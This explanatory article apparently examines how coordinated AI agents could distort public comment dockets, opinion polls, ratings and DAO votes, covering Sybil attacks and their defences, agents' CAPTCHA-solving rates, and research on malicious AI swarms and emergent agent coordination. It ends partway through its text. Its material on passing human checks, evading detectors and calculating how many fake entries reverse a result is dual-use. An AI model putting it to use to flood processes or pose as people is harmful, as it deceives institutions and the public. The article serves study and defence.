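# AI agent blocs in voting, polling and public comment processes

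## What these institutions count, and what they assume

An AI agent bloc is a set of AI agents whose entries in one vote, poll or consultation are correlated, because one actor directs them or because they share a model or instructions. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. It can fill in a form or cast a vote, for example. Blocs matter wherever an institution learns what people want by counting responses, such as comments on a draft regulation, answers to a poll, star ratings on a shopping site or votes in an online organisation.

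Suppose a firm opposes a proposed tax rule and sets a few hundred agents to work against it. On the government's comment site, each agent enters a name and three paragraphs of argument. Some of the agents also have accounts on a survey site where a pollster is asking about the rule, and they answer "oppose" with a sensible reason. An online investors' group is voting on whether to pay for a campaign in favour of the rule, and the agents vote against funding it with tokens the firm has bought. The docket grows by a few hundred comments, the poll grows by a few dozen answers, and the investors' tally moves by the number of tokens. If the firm had used a single agent, only the token tally would be the same.

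Some of this is already happening. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the US tax authorities were receiving an overwhelming number of comments, many machine-written. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found that on seven online survey platforms, between 6 and 41 percent of respondents failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people who took the survey in person. Fully automatic filing with governments is harder to find. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources blamed on AI, and in almost all of them people had a model write the text and did the rest by hand. This may partly reflect what officials can notice, since long machine-written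 letters are easy to recognize, while an agent's entries in a short structured form can look exactly like a person's.

### The institutions

In the United States, a public comment period is when a federal agency accepts written comments on a proposed rule. The comments go into a docket, the online file for that rule, usually on regulations.gov. Agencies must consider the relevant material, and courts expect them to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former officials who answered such comments, points out that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments came in. The number of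 comments agencies published grew from about 46,000 a year between 2000 and 2007 to 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A small number of dockets with very large, organised responses drive the total.

An opt-in panel is a pool of survey takers who signed themselves up, often for a small payment per survey. For a probability sample, the pollster instead picks people at random from a list of the population. Pew Research Center's May 2026 *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents explains that Pew draws addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post, and that nobody can enrol themselves.

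A rating system turns the scores that account holders leave into a published average or a ranking.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that holds funds or runs software through votes tied to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A program on that ledger, called the governance contract, sets how members take part and how much influence each has (Pahari, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, 2026). DAOs usually use token voting, in which a member's voting power is proportional to the governance tokens, units of a cryptocurrency, that the member controls. When members vote on the blockchain itself, software can carry out the result automatically. To avoid the transaction fees for voting this way, most DAOs vote on an outside site such as Snapshot and rely on trusted members to carry out what passes, according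 to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026). *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) notes that some of these outside votes are only "temperature checks" ahead of a later proposal.

| Institution | What it counts | Who checks identity | Does the count bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal comment period | Comments in a docket | No one; at most a test that the sender is human | No; the agency must answer significant points, whatever the totals |
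| Opt-in poll | Completed questionnaires, usually weighted | The panel company, with varying care | No |
| Rating system | Scores from accounts | The site, with varying care | No, though an average can set a ranking automatically |
| DAO token vote | Tokens | No one; a digital signature shows control of an address | On the blockchain, often automatically; elsewhere, trusted members act on it, or it only informs |
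| State election | Ballots from people on the voter roll | Election officials | Yes |

### Three assumptions behind a headcount

A reader can learn something about the public from a total only if each entry comes from one person, that person holds the view in it, and sending it took some effort.

In federal dockets almost nothing enforces the first assumption. Commenters need not disclose who they are and agencies need not verify it, as GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report from Congress's audit office, set out. Any characters typed into the required fields are enough for the form to go through, according to the GAO passage that Federal Times' *How government lags in the who's who of public comments* (2019) quotes. Regulations.gov does run software that tests whether a commenter is human, but ACUS separates this from proof of identity, and the difference is large. Someone who files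 under a thousand names is human every time. (When one actor takes part under many identities like this, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack.)

Anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov used to be able to declare that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that figure to the docket's displayed total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tested this on one docket and saw the count go from 310 to over a million by the next day. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4, 2026. By then, McKenzie (2026) and other reporters had written that a proposed rule about federal grants had drawn nearly half a million comments. Marcum and Haddad put the true number at a little over 164,000. The count can also be too low, since the Environmental Protection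 Agency sometimes posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones.

The second assumption can fail while the first holds. In *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, Aung (2026) calls it fundamental to survey research that answers reflect the respondent's own knowledge, beliefs and experience. Pew Research Center describes real respondents whose answers don't meet this standard because they rush through for the reward and tend to click "yes" or "approve". In dockets, a comment filed under a real person's name may not express that person's view. GAO wrote to people whose email addresses appeared on comments, and between 5 and 30 percent, depending on the agency, answered that they had not made the comment, the news site MeriTalk reported. Both assumptions fail when an AI agent has no person behind it, but they hold when an agent files one comment on the instructions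 of one person who agrees with that comment.

Institutions seldom write down their assumption that making a submission takes effort. That effort kept numbers manageable and showed the reader that the sender cared enough to make it. Schmitz and colleagues argue that many government services were resilient less because of their design than because submissions were difficult, which limited who made them and how well. On their account, people file when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, so making filing easier should bring more submissions. An app for reporting municipal problems in Boston, for instance, raised reports by 33 percent. Their data cannot show how much AI has added, and some of the surges they chart began before ChatGPT existed.

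However, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that when the petition site Change.org gave its users an AI writing tool, the petitions changed but participation did not grow. This is compatible with the earlier finding if writing was never the main obstacle for petitions, whose success depends heavily on promotion outside the site. AI writing tools should matter most where composing the text was the hard part, as with a legal objection or a technical comment. They also matter more to someone who wants to submit a thousand entries than to people who each want to submit one.

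The institutions depend on these assumptions to different degrees. An opt-in poll depends heavily on the first two, because a pollster who reports on 1,600 accounts intends to describe people. It depends little on the third, since the panel pays its members for their effort, and the payment makes automation attractive. Pew Research Center gives the example of five AI accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, which would earn their owner $30,000 a month. Rating systems depend on all three, because a shopper takes four stars to mean that a customer tried the product, liked it and made the effort to say so. Token voting doesn't need the first assumption. A thousand addresses with one token each have the same voting power as one address with a thousand tokens, and the price of the tokens takes the place of effort. A DAO that gives every address one vote does need the first assumption.

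For comment periods, the assumptions needed depend on how the reader uses the comments. An official looking for mistakes in a draft can use a sound argument from any source, although a false name is a problem when the writer claims first-hand knowledge. Anyone who treats the docket as a referendum needs all three assumptions. Tech Policy Press' *The public rejects OMB's federal financial assistance rule* treated it that way, sorting roughly 51,000 comments on the grants rule into 94 percent against and 6 percent for, and calling the verdict on public sentiment clear. ACUS expressly declined to address what consideration, if any, agencies should give to such numbers.

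### Why voter rolls protect state elections

Elections for public office count at most one ballot for each name on a roll of people entitled to vote. Officials control the roll and record who has voted. An agent can write any number of letters, but it cannot add a valid ballot unless another name is added to the roll first. Schmitz and colleagues describe the same kind of limit in taxation, where a rule of one annual return per citizen restricts how much demand agents can add.

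Polls that recruit from a list of addresses share some of this protection. Members of Pew's panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month, so a member who had an AI answer for them would make about $22 a month. *Public opinion trends in American society* also judges the threat to be substantially greater when an AI can opt into a sample than when researchers have identified the participant beforehand.

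Elections are vulnerable through the open channels around the ballot. The surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected include organised campaigns that file bulk challenges to voter rolls, asking US officials to strike names, and every challenge takes up staff time. Pre-election polls, petitions and comment periods on election rules are similarly open. Voter rolls also do nothing to ensure that the second assumption holds, since a voter who copies a chatbot's recommendation onto the ballot has still cast one valid vote.

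### The reversal threshold

The reversal threshold is the number of added entries, all on one side, that reverses a majority. Take n genuine entries, of which a share p, more than half, supports the leading side. The leaders have pn entries and the others have (1 − p)n. If m new entries all go to the trailing side, that side wins when

(1 − p)n + m > pn, which is the same as m > (2p − 1)n.

The right-hand side is the lead, measured in entries. In a poll of 1,600 people that splits 51 to 49, the lead is 0.02 × 1,600 = 32, so 33 added respondents change the leader. In a consultation with 20,000 responses that split 60 to 40, the lead is 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000, so 4,001 added responses are needed. The bloc must make up just over (2p − 1)/2p of the final total, a share that depends on how close the result is but not on the number of entries. That share is about 2 percent in the poll and 17 percent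 in the consultation.

Real polls give similar figures. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, calculated that 10 to 52 added respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Leads that small are within sampling error, so a careful reader would not have relied on them. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 added respondents. Weighting also complicates the calculation, because a pollster with too few young men, for example, counts each one as more than one respondent.

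The threshold also changes what counts as expensive. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew all their tests build an agent to beat them. The tests never detected it, but each completed survey cost $6.23 and paid $1, so the researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would run it to earn money. An actor who wants to change the result doesn't need to make a profit. Thirty-three completed surveys would cost about $206, although the actor would also need accounts on the panel, and the panel would have to select those accounts for that particular poll.

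Other tallies need small changes to the formula. In token voting, n is the number of tokens cast. If members cast 10 million tokens and split 60 to 40, the losing side needs more than 2 million additional tokens to win, and spreading them over more addresses doesn't help. An average rating has no majority to reverse, so the same reasoning instead gives the number of one-star ratings needed to bring it below a chosen level. A product with 200 ratings and an average of 4.5 would drop below 4 after 34 one-star ratings.

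All of this assumes that every added entry favours the trailing side. If only a share q of them does, and q is more than half, the number needed rises to m > (2p − 1)n/(2q − 1). In the poll of 1,600, 33 unanimous added respondents were enough, but more than 320 would be needed if they split 55 to 45. If they split evenly, they shrink the percentage lead but cannot change who is ahead, however many are added.

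## The Sybil attack and the defences against it

In a Sybil attack, one actor takes part under many identities in a system designed for one identity per participant. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Computer scientists first used the term for attacks on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share files or storage without a central server, but the attack works the same way on a poll or a comment docket.

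Suppose 500 comments arrive against the proposed tax rule. If one firm wrote them all under invented names, that is a Sybil attack. If it copied the names from a phone book, that is a Sybil attack with stolen names. (Someone who files a single comment in a neighbour's name, and none in their own, has stolen a name but is still only one participant.) If 500 of the firm's employees agreed among themselves to comment, they colluded, but the comments still came from 500 people. If the firm paid 500 strangers to comment, it bribed them, and the number of commenters is accurate but the comments may not show what those people think. Checking that every commenter is a different person would stop the invented names, but not the employees or the paid strangers. It would stop the stolen names only if commenters had to prove that their names were their own.

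### Moltbook: many agents, few owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on January 27, 2026, shows why the definition has to mention the system's design. Agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts, and the site can rank posts by those votes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Only about 185,000 of the agents had posted or commented. If every owner had at least one of these active agents, the average would be about eleven per owner, though a few people may have owned most of them.

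These numbers don't establish a Sybil attack, because Moltbook had no rule of one agent per person. Linking an agent to a human operator was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). If the participants are agents, someone who registers 88 of them hasn't broken a rule. It looks more like an attack if the owner uses all 88 to push one post up the ranking, since readers will take the votes for 88 separate judgements.

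It is also unclear how many of the accounts were agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected activity from 175,036 accounts but could not determine which ran on their own and which had a person typing, because the site did not check. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) had the same difficulty with the site's first few days, and found so much duplicated text that a few popular templates may account for some of its totals. The 1.5 million figure counted registrations, so it is a poor guide to the number of people or independent agents.

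### Douceur's theorem

The standard result on Sybil attacks comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He asked whether participants who know each other only through messages can tell how many of them there are if no central authority vouches for anyone.

In his model, every message reaches every participant, and nobody can block messages or flood the network. Honest participants each present one identity, while dishonest ones may present as many as they like. These conditions are easier for a defender than those on the real internet, so any defence that fails in the model should fail there too.

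The only way for a participant to check newcomers directly is to set them a task that one participant could not complete for two identities. Douceur considered tasks that use up communication, storage or computation. To test computation, the checker sends each identity a random number and asks it to solve a puzzle built from that number. The solver has to find the solution by trial and error, but the checker can verify it immediately.

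A resource test can't demand more than the weakest honest participant can manage. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of that participant, they can pass as ρ identities (rounded down). A system that admits anyone with an old phone would admit 500 identities from someone whose servers are 500 times as powerful. The test can therefore show that somebody spent the resources, and it can limit the number of identities if the limit on resources is known, but it can't show that two identities belong to two people.

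Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use the same computer to pass repeatedly under different names. Storage is a partial exception, because the checker can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data, but then honest participants have to keep their disks full of it. The organisers of a sixty-day consultation cannot test all commenters at the same time.

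The alternative is to let accepted identities vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker with q accepted identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q testers and collect q vouchers for each. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 50, that yields 200 identities.

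Without a central authority, a defence against Sybil attacks requires that all participants have nearly equal resources, that they are tested simultaneously across the whole system, and that more participants vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants. Douceur proved the limits on each kind of test. He judged, but did not prove, that large systems can't meet these conditions, and this is hard to dispute for any system open to the public.

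He also pointed out that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and a change in how they assign them can remove the protection. The same is true of a website that asks for a phone number.

### The cost condition

Douceur's theorem is about whether an attack is possible, and many possible attacks aren't worth the money. If each accepted identity costs c and the attacker gains G from having k of them, the attack pays when

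G > kc.

An attacker can reverse a majority only if k exceeds the reversal threshold. In the consultation with 20,000 responses split 60 to 40, the 4,001 identities needed would cost about $40 at one cent each, or about $40,000 at $10 each.

The drawback of raising c is that genuine participants pay it too. In this consultation, a charge of one dollar per entry would cost the public $20,000 and the attacker $4,001. The attacker would pay only $401 if the split were 51 to 49. A higher charge may also drive away real people before it deters a firm, because someone with one comment to make has much less to gain from commenting than the firm has from winning. With fewer genuine entries, the attacker would also need fewer identities.

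A Sybil attack costs only as much as the cheapest way to get extra votes. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of the "New Seven Wonders of the World" vote, which anyone with an email address could join online. The organisers sold additional votes, but opening another email account was much cheaper. If identities last, an attacker can also reuse them in many votes, which spreads their cost.

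AI agents lower costs that the formula leaves out. Before agents, an attacker had to write software for each site, or pay people to fill in the forms and make the accounts look different from one another. An agent can do much of this from general instructions. The remaining part of c is the cost of anything the agent can't produce itself.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle on a web page that is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Conitzer and Yokoo note that a CAPTCHA can stop a program from opening accounts in bulk but not a person from opening several by hand. Researchers have tried to design a memory-based test that each person can pass only once, but the results were far too unreliable to use.

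CAPTCHAs were cheap to defeat well before language models. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of Sybil defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, put the price of solving one at a fraction of a cent. At half a cent per puzzle, solving one for each of the 4,001 identities would have cost about $20. Attackers could also copy a puzzle to their own site and have its visitors solve it.

AI agents now remove the need for human solvers, and they have improved quickly. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) still found the best agents far below human level on interactive puzzles. In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, such as dragging a slider into place or clicking icons in order. They repeated the test on pages cluttered with distractions and with harder versions of five of the puzzles. For eight of the puzzles they also ran a version that accepted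 a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt to solve it. The four strongest models had these success rates, in percent:

| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Behaviour also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |

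Checking behaviour lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the same eight kinds of puzzle from 88 percent to under 24 percent. Song and colleagues conclude that agents are not yet reliable substitutes for people at such barriers.

But reliability matters less to an attacker, who can try again, than to someone who wants an assistant to book a ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the site allows retries, an attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, or 1.1 at 90 percent and 2.2 at 45 percent. The best behaviour check in the table therefore only doubles the number of attempts per identity compared with the best result on plain puzzles. To do more, a site has to limit retries or remember who failed, which again requires a way to recognize the same actor. Commercial sites also watch for signals that Song and colleagues did not reproduce, which would make real barriers harder than these.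 But the developers have since replaced the models in the table with stronger ones.

### Phone numbers, deposits and proof of work

Many sites send a code to a phone number and accept one account per number. An agent can type in the code, but phone companies issue the numbers, so an attacker who uses agents saves labour but still has to pay for each number. The protection is only as good as the phone companies' control over who gets numbers in bulk, and it shuts out people without a phone. Limiting accounts per internet address is weaker still. Many people can share one address, so, as Conitzer and Yokoo observe, the limit has to be rather high.

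A deposit works differently, because honest participants get it back. If the site keeps a deposit D whenever it identifies a fake, and it identifies a share d of them, the expected loss per fake identity is dD plus the cost of tying up the money. With a $50 deposit and a 10 percent chance of detection, dD is $5. Agents may well reduce d by giving each account its own style and a plausible history. At a 1 percent chance of detection, dD falls to 50 cents. The attacker with 4,001 identities would still have to find $200,050 in advance, which is a serious obstacle only for some attackers. The deposit is also an obstacle for honest participants who don't have $50 to spare.

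Proof of work applies Douceur's computing puzzle by requiring each identity to show that a computer did a certain amount of calculation. Agents change little here, since the test never involved a person. Douceur identified its weakness, which is that if a phone can solve a puzzle in a reasonable time, someone with a warehouse of processors can solve a great many in the same time. Bitcoin avoids this by not counting identities. The people who run its ledger earn rewards roughly in proportion to the calculation they do, so dividing the work among a thousand names gains nothing. A poll can't use the same method because it would measure computing power instead of opinion.

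All of these defences make the hundredth identity about as hard to obtain as the first. Ideally, a consultation would make the first almost effortless to obtain and the second very hard, which requires some way to recognize when the same person has come back. Personhood credentials, which are digital certificates issued once per person, are meant to provide this.

### Defences based on friendships

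Unlike a comment docket, a social network shows who is connected to whom. In the late 2000s, researchers hoped that this information could replace a central authority. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to each other, but a link to a real user requires that user's consent. The fake accounts should therefore form a region with few links, called attack edges, to the rest of the network.

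A random walk can detect such a bottleneck. It starts at one account, moves to a randomly chosen friend, then to a friend of that friend, and so on. If there are g attack edges and n real users, a walk of l steps from a random real user crosses into the fake region with probability at most gl/n. With a million real users, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that is at most 2 percent. If the real users are well connected, a short walk can also end almost anywhere among them. Computer scientists call such a network fast-mixing.

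SybilGuard, the first of these defences, uses long walks that follow fixed rules at each account, so two walks that cross the same link in the same direction stay together afterwards. A user accepts a stranger if their walks meet. Walks that leave the fake region through the same attack edge therefore follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each of these walks can register only one identity, so the number of fakes that get in through an attack edge is smaller than the number of steps in a walk. In a simulated network of a million users, about 2,000 fakes could get in per attack edge.

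*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced the number of fake identities an attacker can gain per friendship with a real user to about 10, by using many short walks and comparing only the last link of each. Alvisi and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified version. In a network with m links, two users each pick √m links at random, and they trust each other if they picked at least one in common. The chance of that is about 63 percent for two users in the same region, zero for users in unconnected regions, and small for users in regions that share few links. For the fakes to outnumber a million real users, an attacker would need about 500 friendships with real users under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit. In the cost condition, if each of these friendships costs the attacker f, an identity costs f/2,000 under SybilGuard and f/10 under SybilLimit.

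SybilRank, a later method, starts many walks of equal length from several accounts that the operator already trusts. It scores each account by dividing the number of times the walks visit it by its number of friends, and treats accounts with low scores as suspect.

These guarantees depend on the real users forming one fast-mixing region and on attack edges being rare. Yu and colleagues tested the mixing assumption on three real networks and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough. But the operator must first remove everyone with fewer than five links, which in effect treats them as fakes. Alvisi and colleagues found that this step deleted over 85 percent of the accounts in a network of Wikipedia editors.

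Real networks also consist of many close communities with few links between them. According to Alvisi and colleagues, Viswanath and others showed that the defences in effect find the community around a trusted user, so they can't distinguish fake accounts from real people in other communities. Viswanath's group suggested using general methods for finding communities instead, but Alvisi and colleagues proved that an attacker could make one such method accept every fake account through only two attack edges. They recommended the more modest goal of giving each user a list of trustworthy accounts nearby, rather than trying to classify the whole network.

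The assumption that fake accounts have few links to real users, known as attack edges, held up less well. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied more than 660,000 fake accounts that the Chinese social network Renren had caught. Over 70 percent had no link to any other fake account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to real users, an average of about 155 each. With that many attack edges, a limit of ten fakes per attack edge would not exclude any of them.

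The fake accounts got these links because real users accepted 26 percent of their friend requests. When Alvisi and colleagues simulated attacks in which fake accounts sent as many requests as there were real friendships, SybilLimit worked well at an acceptance rate of 1 percent but quickly got worse at higher rates.

Detecting fakes by their behaviour did work on Renren. They sent friend requests much faster than real users, had more of them refused, and made friends who didn't know each other. A detector based on these three signs identified about 99 percent of fakes in a test sample and wrongly flagged about half a percent of real users. Renren used it to ban around 100,000 accounts in six months. Those fakes were crude by current standards, though. An agent that can hold a conversation and wait a day between requests would probably send them much more slowly and have far fewer refused.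 Neither method helps an agency with a comment docket, where commenters have no friends list and may appear only once.

### Voting rules that withstand false names

Another approach is to accept that people can vote repeatedly, but to use a voting rule under which no voter ever gains by casting additional votes. Such a rule is called false-name-proof. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, since one person who prefers A can defeat two who prefer B by voting three times.

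Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which voting rules, including those that use chance, withstand the Sybil attack. He required that the rule treat all options alike and that nobody ever do better by not voting. With two options, the most responsive rule he found chooses an option if every vote is for it, and otherwise flips a coin. If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, each option has an even chance. With more options, the best rule draws two of them at random, ignoring the votes, and then applies the same procedure to that pair.

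A false-name-proof voting rule under which nobody loses by voting can respond to which opinions are present, but not to how many people hold them. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that this is true even if attackers can only repeat the same vote. If you add an exact copy of your vote, false-name-proofness ensures that the copy doesn't help you. It can't hurt you either, because it could have come from a second person with your views, who must not lose by voting. The result must therefore stay the same, so 100 votes to 1 gives the same result as 1 to 1. A rule that treats A and B alike has no grounds for choosing between them at 1 to 1, so it has to use chance.

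A rule like this has reasonable uses. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work on choosing any number of items from a list, where the surviving rules accept an item if at least one voter wants it, or only if all of them do. An official who reads a docket for new arguments does something similar, because the thousandth copy of an argument adds nothing. But no such rule can measure what most people want.

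Better voting rules are possible if extra votes cost something. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) models a choice between two options in which each voter's first vote is free and each additional vote costs c, a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have votes, the paper's best rule lets the leading option win with probability ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so its expected benefit is never more than its cost. Once the lead reaches 1/(2c), the leader is certain to win. Most leads in large electorates are bigger than that, so the rule nearly always agrees with the majority.

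This works less well against an actor with a lot at stake. If the tax rule is worth $1 million to the firm and an identity costs $10, c is 0.00001, and the majority is certain to win only if it leads by at least 50,000 votes. In the consultation that split 60 to 40, a lead of 4,000 would give the majority a 54 percent chance of winning. Groups that share the cost of extra votes also make the defence less effective. Wagman and Conitzer found that with c at 0.1 and support for each side between one third and two thirds, a rule that also withstands such groups contradicts the majority at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates.

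The other defence is to check some identities. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposed testing whether selected groups of votes came from different people and discarding some of those that did not, with as little checking as possible. For example, in a vote of 12,000 to 8,000, showing that 8,001 of the winning votes came from different people is enough to confirm the result, whoever cast the rest.

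## What makes many AI agents a bloc

Identity checks can show how many people are behind a set of votes, but not how many separate judgements the votes reflect. Many AI agents can submit similar entries because one actor directs them, because they coordinate with each other, or because they share a model or a prompt (the instructions a model receives) and reach the same answer without any contact.

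A firm that tells 300 agents to oppose a tax rule is clearly directing them. It can also direct them without telling them to object. For example, it could give each agent an invented life, such as that of a retired accountant or a café owner, and ask what that person would think of the rule. If it chooses only characters whom the rule would hurt, the 300 comments will give different reasons, but the firm will have determined their position by choosing the characters.

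Agents can coordinate without such an actor. In an online investors' group, for example, 300 members might each have an agent that votes for them. The agents might discuss a proposal in a shared channel beforehand and then all vote no, even though they started with different leanings and no member asked them to vote together.

In the hardest case, a million people each privately ask the same assistant how to vote and follow its advice. They are all real voters with one ballot each, and none has heard from the others. But if the assistant leans slightly towards one party, it does so in all of their conversations. Strictly speaking, this is a bloc of people with a common adviser, though it becomes a bloc of agents if they let the assistant fill in an online ballot or questionnaire for them.

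These causes often combine. A firm's agents usually run on one model, so they would act alike even on matters where the firm gave them no instructions.

### Malicious AI swarms

Most writing on directed agents concerns propaganda on social media. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. Under this definition, the agents also adapt in real time to people and platforms, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

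They list five capacities that matter for influence campaigns. One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronize from time to time. The agents could map social networks to find receptive communities, and imitate people well enough to get past detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. They could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. They could stay in a community around the clock for long periods, gradually changing how its members talk.

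The evidence so far is stronger for the individual techniques a swarm could use than for swarms themselves. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. As their example of earlier methods, Schroeder and colleagues use the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, which people ran. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The claim that swarms will do better is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues write that the harm to democracy depends on how platforms and governments respond.

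A year later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, their study of the risks in Africa, excludes botnets that repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule, however large, because these don't adapt. It ranks AI-enabled campaigns by how much the software does without people. The examples in the right-hand column apply these levels to the tax rule.

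| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages | Staff generate 300 letters and file them by hand |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Speaks through many accounts with distinct identities, which people largely direct | Staff run 300 invented commenters, each with its own style |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | Agents notice which arguments get replies and switch to those |
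| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Agents abandon the docket and turn to a poll |

Schroeder and colleagues treat the top level as speculative. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts while models supply volume.

The lower levels are enough to distort a count, though. Memory and adaptation help an agent that has to win people's trust over months, but an agent only has to fill in a comment form or questionnaire once. The 33 added respondents who would change the leader in a poll of 1,600 need no contact with each other. The lack of confirmed swarms is therefore weak evidence that dockets and polls are free of blocs.

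### Experiments on coordination

Agents can settle on a common choice just by interacting repeatedly in pairs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Each turn, two randomly drawn agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five turns, and the prompt never mentioned a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole population was using one letter by the fifteenth round, while the oldest model took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

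Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. Offered only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 with an empty memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time in 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third turn, they chose M 56 percent of the time, because they reacted differently to the same history of wins and losses when the two letters were swapped. Later encounters strengthened this preference until the group agreed on M, a bias that testing the agents one at a time would have missed.

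Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. With Llama 3, in the most favourable case, everyone converted when these agents made up just 2 percent of the population, or one agent in 48. With Llama 2, it could take 67 percent. In a similar earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent.

The experiments used older models that chose between meaningless letters and earned points for agreeing. An agent voting on a budget has arguments to consider and an owner's instructions to follow, and it may gain nothing by matching the others. The experiments show that agents can form a bloc that nobody designed, and that a few committed outsiders can sometimes redirect it. No one knows how often this would happen with real proposals.

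*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), from Emilio Ferrara's group at the University of Southern California and its collaborators, studied agents that do have a cause. On a simulated social network, ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag, while another 40 imitated ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In one setting the campaigners knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five steps to propose strategies, which a separate agent combined into a plan. Each setting ran three times for 50 steps.

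| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Campaigners' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |
| Similarity of posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

On several measures, telling the agents who their teammates were had almost as much effect as letting them plan together. In the "goal only" condition, agents that had not been introduced already directed 82 percent of their re-shares to each other, perhaps because at first only they knew the hashtag. Their posts were already nearly as alike as they ever became, so most of the similarity in wording came from the common goal and instructions rather than from coordination.

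The campaign's reach grew less. Ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaigners knew only their goal and 1.19 times when they planned together, while the number of comments stayed about the same. Since the ordinary users were also language models, the simulation can't show how people would have reacted.

### Correlation without contact

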